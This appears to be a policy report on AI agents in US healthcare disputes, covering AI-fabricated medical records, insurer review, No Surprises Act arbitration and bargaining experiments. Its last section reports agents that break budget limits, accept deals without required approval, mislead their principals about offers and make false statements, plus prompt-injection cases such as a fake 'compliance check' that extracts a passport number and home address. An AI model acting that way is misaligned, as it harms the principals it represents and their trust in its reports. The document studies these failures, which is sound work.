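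These suits have an uncertain future. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one constitutional challenge to them but sent the case back to a lower court to consider two others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

### When the claimant's AI writes the record

Doctors wrote medical notes largely to treat patients, but the notes were never neutral evidence, because clinics have always known that insurers read them. A detailed false note used to take time to write, and AI eliminates most of that time. AI can also tailor the text to the insurer's published criteria, as Bradford Bichey's product does for honest requests. HHS OIG warns that fraudsters can now quickly produce a realistic record for every false claim.

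An example with invented numbers shows how this weakens the evidence. Suppose 80% of patients whose doctors want an MRI have had six weeks of therapy. A convincing note accompanies 95% of the genuine requests and 10% of the others, because most people won't bother to fabricate one. Fewer than 3% of the requests with a convincing note are false. If AI raises the 10% to 60%, almost 14% are false. Northfield's reviewers could read every page as carefully as before, and the share of false requests among those they approve would still be about five times as large.

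Honest notes have become harder to interpret too. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products tested left something out. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that AI notes were generally longer than the doctor's own but recorded fewer symptoms. The scribe often got the physical examination wrong because the doctor had not described the results aloud. If a note records no examination, an insurer can't tell whether the doctor skipped it or did it without describing the results.

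Good presentation is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared only 18 pairs of notes. The AI versions scored higher overall, especially for organisation, but slightly lower for accuracy. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found that errors were infrequent, but the doctors using the scribe had checked their own notes.

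Agreement between documents is weaker evidence when the same software writes them all. A single mistake can appear in the visit note, the authorization request and the appeal, and look like confirmation. If software also codes the visit and sends the claim, fewer employees see enough to become whistleblowers.

Northfield could check the record against something the clinic's software did not write, such as the therapist's claims, a laboratory's own report or Reyes's answer to a short question. This would be more useful than asking another AI whether the record looks machine-written. HHS OIG wants CMS to explore tools for detecting AI-written records, but they would be of limited use here because honest clinics use AI scribes too.

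### Checking the insurer

Elm Street has the same problem checking Northfield's statements. When Northfield refuses the scan, the clinic wants to know whether Northfield applied its published criteria and whether the reviewer read the therapist's notes.

The first question is easier to answer. Elm Street can apply the published rule to the records it sent with 200 denied requests, perhaps using the same software that hospitals bought to prepare for audits. If 30 of the patients had clearly completed six weeks of therapy, Northfield needs to explain why it denied their requests. But this works only if the published rule is the whole rule. Insurers can keep their claims edits secret, and a questionnaire doesn't have to show how the software scores the answers. Honest reviewers can also disagree about whether a patient meets a rule such as "therapy must have been adequate."

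It is much harder to find out whether anyone read the file. A provider can learn from Medicare's system that the reviewer has the documents, but a reviewer can have 80 pages and open none of them. Northfield could supply an access log. If the log shows that the file was open for only 12 seconds, no person read it. A longer time is only weak evidence that someone did, and the log comes from Northfield's own computers.

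A denial would be more informative if it quoted the passage it relied on. In the ear tube case, the surgeon would have seen at once whether the reviewer had stopped reading at the word "acute". An AI reviewer could easily quote passages, but it could also make the decision first and choose a quotation afterward.

A clinic that knew the reviewer's name could check whether the reviewer had a licence and the right specialty. ProPublica reported that a doctor who handled appeals for Cigna had a history of malpractice payments, which a newspaper had covered before Cigna hired him. That history is a reason to ask who makes these decisions, but it doesn't show whether he read the files.

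A regulator could test directly whether an insurer's reviewers read the records they receive. It could send the insurer 100 realistic requests for invented patients, with six weeks of therapy recorded on page nine, and another 100 that were identical except that page nine recorded two weeks. If the insurer approved both groups at the same rate, its reviewers were not using page nine. The insurer must not be able to recognise the test cases, and somebody would have to pay for the reviewers' time. But the regulator would know the right answers without trusting either side's records.

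Audits could also check for both overpayments and underpayments. Medicare's recovery auditors found overpayments in 37% of the reviews they completed by hand in 2011 and underpayments in 6%. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result could similarly check a random sample of private insurers' denials.

The deterrence formula applies to insurers as well. If Northfield wrongly refuses to pay the $336 it owes for Reyes's scan, and 10% of such refusals are discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $3,024. The cost of handling an appeal, about $50 in the earlier example, is far less than that. If Northfield only has to pay what it already owed, it gains whenever nobody objects. The False Claims Act can apply to insurers that falsely claim federal money, but refusing to pay a clinic is not in itself such a claim.

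AI agents representing opposing parties will be able to produce plausible records to support almost any claim, including the claim that they considered the other side's evidence. To verify an agent's statements, the other side needs evidence that did not come from the agent or the party it represents. Where no such evidence exists, the penalty for lying has to be large enough to deter it.

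## Appeals and arbitration at machine volume

If Northfield refuses Dana Reyes's MRI, the quickest remedy is often a peer-to-peer review, a phone call in which Reyes's doctor explains the case to a doctor who works for Northfield and may be able to reverse the refusal. The call takes both doctors' time, and insurers largely set their own rules for it, such as how soon the clinic must request it.

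Reyes can also file an internal appeal, or let the clinic file it for her. Northfield must then give the case to someone who took no part in the first decision. Private plans generally give patients 180 days to appeal. The plans must decide within 30 days when the patient has not yet had the care, 60 days when the patient has, and 72 hours when the case is urgent.

If Northfield still refuses, Reyes can ask for an external review. An independent organisation then decides whether the scan is medically necessary, normally within 45 days, and Northfield has to accept the result. In Medicare Advantage the patient doesn't have to ask, because an insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to an outside reviewer.

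External review mainly covers questions of medical judgment. It wouldn't help Elm Street recover the $250 for the unauthorized three-dimensional images. That dispute is between the clinic and Northfield, and their contract determines how they settle it.

### Reading a reversal rate

Most denials go unchallenged. PHTI cites Medicare Advantage figures showing that patients and providers appealed 12% of denials and won 82% of those appeals. KFF's figures for 2025 show a lower reversal rate of 67%.

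Out of 1,000 denials, 120 would lead to an appeal, and about 98 of those appeals (82%) would succeed. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Nobody has tested the other 880. If all 880 were correct, about 10% of the 1,000 denials were wrong, and if none were, 98% were wrong. This range assumes that every appeal ended correctly. Some reversals happen because the clinic sent a missing document only on appeal, in which case the insurer's first answer may have been reasonable.

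Suppose 200 denials are wrong. The table shows what would happen if AI made appeals so cheap that providers contested every denial.

| | Selective appeals | Every denial appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong denials (all succeed) | 98 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct denials (all fail) | 22 | 800 |
| Reversal rate | 82% | 20% |

The reversal rate falls from 82% to 20% although the insurer makes exactly the same decisions as before, so a regulator who saw only the rate might wrongly conclude that denials had become more accurate. Another 102 patients get care they were entitled to, and the insurer has 880 more appeals to read. At $50 each, those appeals cost $44,000, or about $431 for each additional denial corrected. That may be worth paying to correct the denial of a $620 scan, but not of a $50 claim.

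PHTI lists appeals among the documents that providers' AI tools can now write, but it doesn't estimate how many appeals they produce. A separate process, in which insurers and providers argue about price, provides better evidence of what happens when disputes become routine.

### Arbitration under the No Surprises Act

A patient may choose a hospital in her insurer's network and still have her scan read by a radiologist outside it. Before 2022, the radiologist could often bill her for whatever the insurer didn't pay. The No Surprises Act limits her share to roughly what she would have paid an in-network doctor, and leaves the insurer and the radiologist to settle the rest. Their procedure is the closest American healthcare comes to institutions bargaining under a fixed protocol.

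1. The insurer makes an initial payment or refuses to pay. It must also disclose a benchmark called the qualifying payment amount, which is the median rate in its own contracts for that service.
2. Either side can open a negotiation, which lasts 30 business days.
3. If they don't agree, either side can file for arbitration. The filer proposes one of the certified arbitration firms, and the other side can object.
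4. Each side submits one offer without seeing the other's. The arbitrator must choose one of the two and can't split the difference.
5. The loser pays the arbitrator's fee. For the next 90 days, the filer can't bring another dispute against the same party over the same or a similar service.

The 90-day "cooling-off period" is supposed to encourage the two sides to settle similar cases at the price the arbitrator chose. CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026) gives dispute volumes for the first four years but is inconclusive about whether the cooling-off period reduced them.

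| Year | Disputes filed |
|---|---|
| 2022 (from April 15) | 200,184 |
| 2023 | 679,317 |
| 2024 | 1,463,868 |
| 2025 | 2,559,375 |

The government had expected about 22,000 disputes a year, according to an August 2026 analysis by Hoadley and Watts, *Spending On IDR Process*. The 2025 total was 116 times that, and another 1.75 million disputes arrived in the first half of 2026.

Arbitration is still the exception. Hoadley and Watts cite an insurance industry survey in which providers accepted 76% of initial payments and negotiation settled another 18%, leaving 6% for arbitration. If those figures are right, negotiation resolves three-quarters of the claims that providers contest. But CMS has heard many reports that some parties don't negotiate seriously and that some notices list vast numbers of services at once.

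A few companies file most of the disputes. According to CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, the top ten filers brought 66% of the disputes in the second half of 2025. The top three brought 38%: HaloMD, which files on behalf of providers, and the physician companies Team Health and SCP Health. The concentration is greater when each service is counted separately, because a single dispute can cover a batch of services. By that measure, Radiology Partners, HaloMD and Team Health accounted for more than three-quarters of the 2025 total. Many small practices don't seem to use the process, though they may also feel underpaid.

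Providers won 85% of the decisions in the second half of 2025. Insurers' failure to take part explains little of this. An arbitrator must rule against a party that doesn't submit an offer or pay its fees, but such defaults made up only 17% of decisions, and providers won 84% of the rest.

### Why final offers should be moderate

An arbitrator who has to pick one offer can punish a greedy one by choosing the other. To see how this should work, suppose Northfield and an out-of-network radiologist disagree about a price. Neither knows exactly what the arbitrator will think is fair, but both expect it to follow a normal distribution with a mean of $500 and a standard deviation of $80. The arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the fair price. If Northfield offers $400, the radiologist's choices look like this:

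| Radiologist's offer | Chance of winning | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 73% | $473 |
| $600 | 50% | $500 |
| $700 | 27% | $480 |
| $800 | 11% | $442 |

The radiologist does best by asking for about $600. Asking for one more dollar would bring in another 50 cents on average, because the radiologist wins half the time. But it would also raise the midpoint between the offers by 50 cents, which would cut the chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point. Because winning pays $200 more than losing, that lower chance costs 50 cents on average and cancels the gain. Northfield faces the same trade-off in reverse, so neither side gains by changing its offer.

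The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Let *a* be the insurer's offer, *b* the provider's, and *P* the chance that the fair price is below their midpoint, so that the insurer wins. The average payment is *aP* + *b*(1 − *P*). The insurer chooses *a* to make this as small as possible and the provider chooses *b* to make it as large as possible. If *f* is the probability density at the midpoint, their two conditions are

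*P* = (*b* − *a*)*f*/2 and 1 − *P* = (*b* − *a*)*f*/2.

Both can hold only if *P* is one half, which puts the midpoint at the mean. The gap between the offers is then 1/*f*, which for a normal distribution is √(2π), or about 2.5, standard deviations. With a standard deviation of $80, the gap is $201, so the offers are about $400 and $600.

A more predictable arbitrator brings the offers closer together. With a standard deviation of $40, the offers would be about $450 and $550. In either case the average payment is $500, so the two sides could agree on $500 in advance and save the fees.

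### Why they aren't

In 2025 the median award was 445% of the benchmark when providers won and 105% when insurers won. For a service with a $500 benchmark, that would mean offers of about $2,225 and $525. The model would produce a gap that wide only if the standard deviation were about $680, more than the benchmark. This comparison is rough because the two medians come from different disputes, but the gap is much wider than the one between $400 and $600.

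One reason is that the two sides disagree about where the middle is. Insurers often base their offers on the benchmark, while providers often base theirs on past out-of-network payments and in-network rates. Providers say the benchmark is too low, and a federal appeals court gave them some support in August 2026 when it ruled that insurers can't include "ghost rates" (contract prices for services the provider doesn't perform) or leave out bonus payments when they calculate it (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *5th Circuit strikes down No Surprises billing benchmark in win for providers*). But a low benchmark can't explain most of the gap. Hoadley and Watts estimated that arbitration cost $16.6 billion in 2025, and assuming that the fair price was twice the benchmark lowered this estimate by only about $2.3 billion.

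The arbitrators also differ far more than the model assumes. In the last quarter of 2025, one firm, Island Peer Review Organization, ruled for providers in 99.4% of cases, with a median award of six times the benchmark. Another, Medical Evaluators of Texas, ruled for them in 54.5%, with a median award of 1.6 times the benchmark. The firms with the highest win rates and awards also received the most cases. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases each firm received. But providers file nearly all the disputes and can propose the arbitrator. Because arbitrators earn a fee for each eligible case, a firm that favored insurers could expect less work. In October 2026, insurer and employer groups asked CMS to stop approving arbitrators until it had stricter standards (Hughes, 2026, *Insurers, employers urge CMS to pause No Surprises arbiter recertifications*).

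In the model, an insurer that keeps losing should raise its offer. If Northfield offered $300 instead of $400 against the radiologist's $600, it would lose 73% of the time and pay $520 on average. Real insurers may still have reasons to stay low. Providers cite past payments as evidence, so a higher offer now could make many later disputes more expensive. And when an insurer only administers an employer's self-funded plan, the employer pays the award.

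Providers seem to face little penalty for asking for more. The Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Process and Data Analysis for 2024* (Rosso and Shen, 2025) reports that the median winning offer for nerve and muscle procedures rose from just over 3 times the benchmark in early 2023 to nearly 17 times by the end of 2024. Hoadley and Watts found little evidence that offers are moving towards the center after more than three years.

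### What the disputes cost

Hoadley and Watts put the total cost from 2022 to 2025 at $22.4 billion. Of this, $15.6 billion is the amount by which awards exceeded the benchmark. Most of that is a transfer from insurers and employers to providers, not a waste of resources. Fees account for another $2.7 billion, and the two sides' paperwork for $4.2 billion.

The paperwork figure is the least certain. It is the number of disputes multiplied by $857, the government's estimate of what both sides spend on each one. That estimate dates from when the government expected 22,000 disputes a year, and a company that files hundreds of thousands can probably handle each one for much less. But the figure also leaves out lawsuits and the commissions that providers pay to companies like HaloMD.

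Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, funded this work. The Employee Benefit Research Institute's separate, smaller estimate is that disputes closed in 2025 added $8.39 billion to what health plans owed, or 63 cents for every $100 of employer plan costs (Atta, 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). HaloMD published a study claiming that the Act has instead saved at least $1 billion on out-of-network emergency care, but independent experts questioned its method (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *HaloMD says No Surprises is lowering spending on emergency care*).

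Patients seem to have gained the protection Congress promised, since few now complain of surprise bills. They may pay for part of that protection through higher premiums. New York's plan for state employees attributed more than $200 million in extra payments to arbitration, which it called a main cause of a nearly 10% premium increase in 2025.

### Disputes that don't belong there

Before deciding on a price, the arbitrator has to check that the dispute is eligible. It may fall under a state law instead, or the cooling-off period may not be over. CMS says these checks are the main cause of delay.

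The share of disputes that arbitrators found ineligible fell from 69% in the first months of 2022 to 19% in the second half of 2025, partly because CMS added automatic checks for duplicates and other errors. But volume grew so much that arbitrators still found about 260,000 disputes ineligible in those six months, more than the total number filed in 2022.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, thinks the real share is higher. Its survey of members found that as many as 39% of the disputes filed in 2024 were ineligible, including some over Medicare claims and some that an arbitrator had already decided (AHIP, 2025). AHIP points out that arbitrators lose their fee when they reject a dispute, which gives them a reason to accept doubtful ones. But insurers also raise many doubtful objections. They challenged 42% of disputes in the second half of 2025, so more than half of their challenges must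 have failed.

Several insurers have accused HaloMD in court of abusing the process, but so far they have lost. *Judge tosses another No Surprises lawsuit against HaloMD* (Olsen, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed a case in Georgia in July 2026, after similar dismissals in California and Texas. A dismissal normally depends on whether the law allows the suit, not on whether the accusations are true. Still, these cases suggest that insurers can't count on the courts to remove bad filings once they have been submitted.

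It is unclear how much of this volume involves AI, because the published data don't show who or what wrote a filing. People still do a lot of the work. One mid-sized insurer reported that more than 400 of its employees work on these disputes. Hoadley and Watts also mention a report by the news outlet STAT that HaloMD allegedly told its staff to move quickly through submissions without verifying required steps. The growth in disputes is therefore evidence of the effect of profitable filing rather than the effect of AI, which would make each filing even cheaper.

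### A lower price for filing

Both sides pay the government an administrative fee for each dispute. The government raised it to $350 for 2023 (American Hospital Association, 2022), but a court struck down that fee in August 2023. The next rule set it at $115 (California Hospital Association), and it has been $15 for disputes filed since June 11, 2026. CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) explains that the government wanted the process to be accessible while covering its costs.

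The loser also pays the arbitrator, who charges between $425 and $800 per dispute in 2026. Suppose the arbitrator charges $600 and the provider has an 85% chance of winning. Excluding preparation, filing used to cost the provider $205 on average ($115 plus 15% of $600), and now costs $105. A dispute is therefore worth filing if a win would bring in at least $124 more than the initial payment, down from $241.

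Batching reduces the cost per service further. For 25 services in one dispute, the highest arbitrator's fee is $1,125. With the same 15% chance of paying it, the average cost is $184, or about $7 per service. The new rule allows up to 50 services in a batch and gives some specialties more freedom to combine them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Answered 6.3 Million Arbitrations With a $15 Administrative Fee* (2026) describes an official example in which a radiologist combines one patient's head scan with another's chest X-ray after separate car accidents. The rule also shortens the cooling-off period for batches to 30 business days.

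Lawyers and policy experts expect the changes to bring more disputes overall, though they aren't sure how many. Larger batches could reduce the number of separate disputes, and radiologists had complained that the old limits kept them from grouping their claims. But an overall increase seems likely, especially since delay no longer discourages anyone much. The median decision time fell from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 days by the end of 2025. In November 2026 the government also replaced its single-submission forms with a portal where companies can file and track all their disputes (Vaidya, 2026, *Feds unveil portal to track No Surprises disputes*).

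The same rule should make eligibility easier to check. Insurers will have to put a code on the remittance advice that shows whether the Act applies to a claim, and list their plans in a federal registry. Both sides will have to document their negotiations through the portal, and arbitrators will have to decide on eligibility within five business days. The price has already fallen, but most of these changes start only after the government announces that the software is ready, and in mid-November the registry still had no date.

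The order matters because, when the eligibility check is weak, only a high fee deters ineligible disputes. Suppose an ineligible dispute has a 10% chance of slipping through and earning the provider $400, so that it is worth $40 on average. Filing it would lose money on average at the old $115 fee, but at $15 it is profitable unless preparing it costs more than $25. A person's time could easily cost that much, while an AI agent might prepare the filing for a few cents. For the $15 fee alone to deter such filings, the check would have to stop all but about one in 27.

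Going back to a high fee for everyone would also keep small practices from contesting real underpayments. It would be fairer to charge more only when a filing is ineligible. Hoadley and Watts suggest penalties for companies that file many ineligible disputes, and insurers that raise baseless objections could face the same charge. Any process for settling disputes between AI agents will need similar penalties, because the effort of writing a complaint will no longer deter bad ones. The process has to check eligibility before anyone argues the merits, and charge more for an ineligible filing than the filer could expect to gain from it.

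## Experiments with AI agents that bargain against each other

Hospitals and insurers bargain over the prices in their contracts, and AI agents could one day do it for them. The best evidence on how such agents behave comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026, in which agents bargained mostly over used goods, consumer products and supply contracts. None of the experiments includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

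### Dividing the surplus

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, one agent sold a broken folding bike for $65. In a parallel run with the same buyer and seller, a weaker model acted for the seller and sold the bike for $38.

Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. Any price between these reservation values leaves both better off. Together they gain $50, which economists call the surplus, and the price determines how they divide it.

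| What the seller's agent does | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains well | $65 | $35 | $15 |
| Bargains badly | $38 | $8 | $42 |
| Reveals that the seller would take $30 | $30 | $0 | $50 |
| Ignores the seller's limit | $25 | −$5 | $55 |
| Holds out for $85 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

With these values, the weaker model cost the seller $27, or about three-quarters of the possible $35 gain. But an agent that bargains too hard can do even worse, because the seller gets nothing without a deal.

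### Stronger and weaker models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave each of 69 employees $100 and a Claude agent to trade for them. The agents bargained over more than 500 items on the company's chat system, and nobody approved the deals. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

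Across 782 sales, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Those are large differences when the median price was $12.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. They had also seen the results of all four runs before they answered, whereas in a real market someone who sold a bike for $38 would never see that it could have sold for $65.

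An earlier study found a similar gap with older models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, buy and sell 50 products ranging from electronics to houses. Every model faced every other at five different budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. In the cases that every pairing completed, weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more than it paid when buying from a copy of itself. When they sold to it, they earned 7–14% less.

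GPT-4o-mini, the toughest seller, had the highest profit margin but closed so few deals that its total profit was lower than that of several more flexible models.

The advantage of a stronger model becomes less reliable when the two sides use models from different AI companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of cases and, not counting the cost of delay, captured 95.4% of the available surplus. But they took almost three rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would in theory take 1.25.

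Among models from the same company, the stronger model got better terms. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, for example, cut the buyer's share of the surplus from 37.9% to 35.2%. Differences between companies were often larger. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. A clinic choosing an agent would therefore want to know how the model performs as a seller against the insurer's model, which a general ranking of models doesn't measure.

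### How much the instructions matter

Principals can also try to improve their agent's results by changing its instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Liang and Xu report 182,812 negotiations for a later version.

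Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less out of each one, while those with more dominant instructions got more from the deals they made. The best all-round agent worked out its price limits and what the other side probably wanted before it negotiated. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked near the top for its own gains.

In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on whether items sold or at what price. This is probably partly because a market of 69 people can't reveal small effects that show up in 120,000 negotiations. The entrants in the competition also tested and refined their instructions, while the employees gave theirs in interviews that lasted less than ten minutes.

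In Liang and Xu's experiments, each agent's prompt described how much the agent would lose from delay, and these descriptions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the surplus. A company could tell its agent to act more patient than the company really is, but the benefit would probably be smaller than in the experiments, where the agents knew each other's patience. A real counterparty would have no reason to believe the claim.

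### Broken limits and revealed secrets

Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to exceed a budget and sellers' agents not to sell below cost. Some did so anyway.

| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Agents overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, so buyers with little money faced the greatest risk. When budgets were generous, several models told the seller their budget when asked, although their instructions said not to unless necessary, and some then paid more than the list price.

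Newer models repeat part of this pattern. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time, the middle group 0.6% and the strongest group never. A company that uses a cheap model for routine deals therefore still needs software that checks each contract for a loss before the model accepts it.

Agents seem to be worse at keeping a limit secret than at respecting it. Liu tested 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 1,435 negotiations each. The agent acted for a simulated principal, and the other side followed a script. Depending on the model, agents accepted terms below the principal's limit in 1–26% of negotiations and revealed the limit to the other side in 2–80%.

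In one of these negotiations, a broadband company offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165, then added that she would file a complaint unless she got at least $145. The company gave her exactly $145.

Liu measured the effect of disclosure for two models and found that when an agent revealed its principal's limit in one sentence, the principal lost about 30% of the best achievable gain. The scripted opponent always exploited the disclosure, but today's AI agents often fail to, so the loss against a real agent might be smaller.

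In 2–23% of negotiations, agents also accepted a deal or shared a document without the principal's required approval. When the principal tightened the limit halfway through, 13% of later agreements met only the old limit. Overall, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of the agent's duties, so reaching a deal doesn't prove that the agent served its principal well.

These rates may understate how well the best agents perform. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and switched off or limited reasoning in the tested models that had it. Still, a simple program without AI, written with some knowledge of how the test worked, succeeded in 92% of negotiations, compared with 75% for the best model tested.

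### False statements

There is much less evidence on whether agents misstate facts. In Project Deal, one agent discussing a day with a colleague's dog falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was role-playing a person chatting online. The false claim was harmless there, but a hospital's agent that did the same might invent a symptom.

An agent can also mislead its own principal. Liu's agents sometimes asked the principal to approve an amount the other side had never offered. One small OpenAI model did this in 27% of negotiations, and no other model did it in more than 7%. Some of these requests may have been clumsy attempts to get a counteroffer approved.

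Liu did not report how often agents made false claims to the other side. An insurer would need to know that rate before trusting a hospital's agent, and it is hard to estimate from the experiments.

### Steering the other side's agent

An agent may mistake part of the other side's message for an instruction, and exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent later made an offer worse than the position it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. The tactic led opponents to rate the agent among the least pleasant 4% to deal with, which hurt its overall ranking.

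Liu's scripted counterparty used a similar trick. In one negotiation, it falsely claimed that a "compliance check" required AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and the customer's agent supplied both. Depending on the model, agents followed injected instructions in 5–57% of the negotiations that contained them. False deadlines and invented company policies, which might work on a person, had almost no effect.

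The best models of 2025 were already much harder to manipulate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses advertised fake awards and reviews or hid instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden instructions often sent every payment to the dishonest business. Liu found the same weakness in small models released as recently as 2026, so it seems to depend more on a model's strength than on its age.

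A business in this market could also gain an advantage without deception by answering first. Every model chose the first proposal it received 60–100% of the time, which gave quick businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. These were 2025 models, and it isn't clear whether newer ones behave the same way.

This bias matters more to a shopper than to Elm Street, which negotiates with one insurer at a time. But an agent that takes the first acceptable offer will also tend to settle for too little. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with large budgets often accepted the first price they could afford, and got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller than those with tight budgets.

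### Fixed formats and free conversation

A fixed format for offers makes a deal somewhat more likely, at least between weak models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide two goods, 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a joint value of 400 points. Splitting both goods equally gives 300, or 75% of the maximum.

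The agents talked freely, used a fixed message format, or used that format with software that checked each message before delivery. The format was designed to fit A2A, an existing protocol for communication between agents. Each combination of model and method had 30 trials.

| Model and result | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: reached a deal | 90% | 100% | 100% |
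| Llama 3.1 8B: share of best joint value | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout: reached a deal | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout: share of best joint value | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The joint values count only trials that ended in a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts of the smaller model's three conversations recorded as failures and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed. The model's true success rate without a format was about 97%, so a format could improve it very little. The smaller model also did barely better than an equal split under any method, which suggests that a format can help two agents confirm a deal without helping them find a good one.

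A second experiment tested whether agents bid honestly when the rules reward honesty. Three agents submitted sealed bids for an item. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so no agent could gain by bidding anything other than what the item was worth to it. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was honest in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B's was honest in only one. The agent that valued the item most won every time, so checking only who won would not have revealed the difference. These are small, older models, and the experiment needs repeating with stronger ones.

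Changing the format can also change who gains. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, but with two of the three Google models the surplus shifted towards sellers. A rule that bans free conversation may therefore favor one side, depending on which models each side uses. Insurers and hospitals would have a reason to lobby for the format that suited their own agents, as they did with earlier standards.

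A fixed format is also useful because software can check it. In a test with one model, Liu added a check on binding actions, such as accepting an offer. The check blocked nearly all unauthorized agreements but did nothing to stop the agent from revealing secrets in its messages.

### Varied negotiations that all end the same way

Simulated negotiations would be a cheap way to test a new rule before real hospitals and insurers had to follow it, but only if the simulated agents behave roughly as people would. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, tested whether they do, using models from four families, including GPT-5.2. Five agents had 15 turns to negotiate a regulation, and an authority would then decide anything left unsettled.

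Agents that kept no structured notes failed to reach agreement in 314 of 315 runs. Switching on the models' reasoning did not produce agreement in any of 135 runs, but it could make the negotiations look much more realistic. In a scenario about electricity shortages, DeepSeek V3.2's agents gave some ground in 14 of 15 runs and each negotiation unfolded differently, but none ended in agreement. GPT-5.2's negotiations with reasoning did not look realistic, because its agents made a counteroffer on every turn.

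Agreement was possible under these rules, since simple programs that conceded more as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 runs. When the agents wrote short notes on each side's concessions and the issues still open, they settled in 141 of 180 runs. Giving them a ready-made summary of how much each side had conceded didn't help.

Refusing to settle can be sensible when an authority will decide for free, but people don't refuse 314 times out of 315. Under the No Surprises Act, insurers and providers can also take payment disputes to an arbitrator, yet most of these disputes end before arbitration. The agents in Liang and Xu's experiments almost always agreed, probably because only two agents were bargaining and delay reduced what they could gain.

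If researchers used agents like Andric's to predict how hospitals would respond to a new rule, they might conclude that the rule would stop all agreements, when the agents themselves were the cause. They should first check that the agents reach agreement about as often as people do under existing rules, even if the agents' dialogue is lively and varied.

### An insurer's agent against a provider's agent

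No published study seems to have had an insurer's agent bargain with a provider's agent. Liu's agents represented only consumers, and the insurers and hospital billing offices they faced were scripted.

The closest experiment is *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a healthcare system with 20 apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents. One GPT-5.5 agent submitted prior authorization requests for a provider, and another reviewed them for an insurer. The provider's agent handled 30.4% of the 23 cases correctly when it worked alone. When success required both agents to do everything right, they failed in every case.

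The fall to zero could be bad luck. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 32% of similar insurer tasks on its own. If the two agents' successes were independent, both would succeed in about 10% of cases, or roughly two of the 23. How they failed is more informative. In 18 cases, the agents never got through the medical director's decision. Five cases called for a phone call between the two sides' doctors, but the provider's agent never requested one.

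Chen and colleagues measured whether the agents completed the work correctly, not which side gained. A test of opposed agents would have to measure both. Researchers could write authorization requests with known correct decisions, bury some of the evidence deep in the records, and count wrong approvals, wrong denials and invented evidence. They should also record the number of rounds, both sides' costs and the patient's wait.

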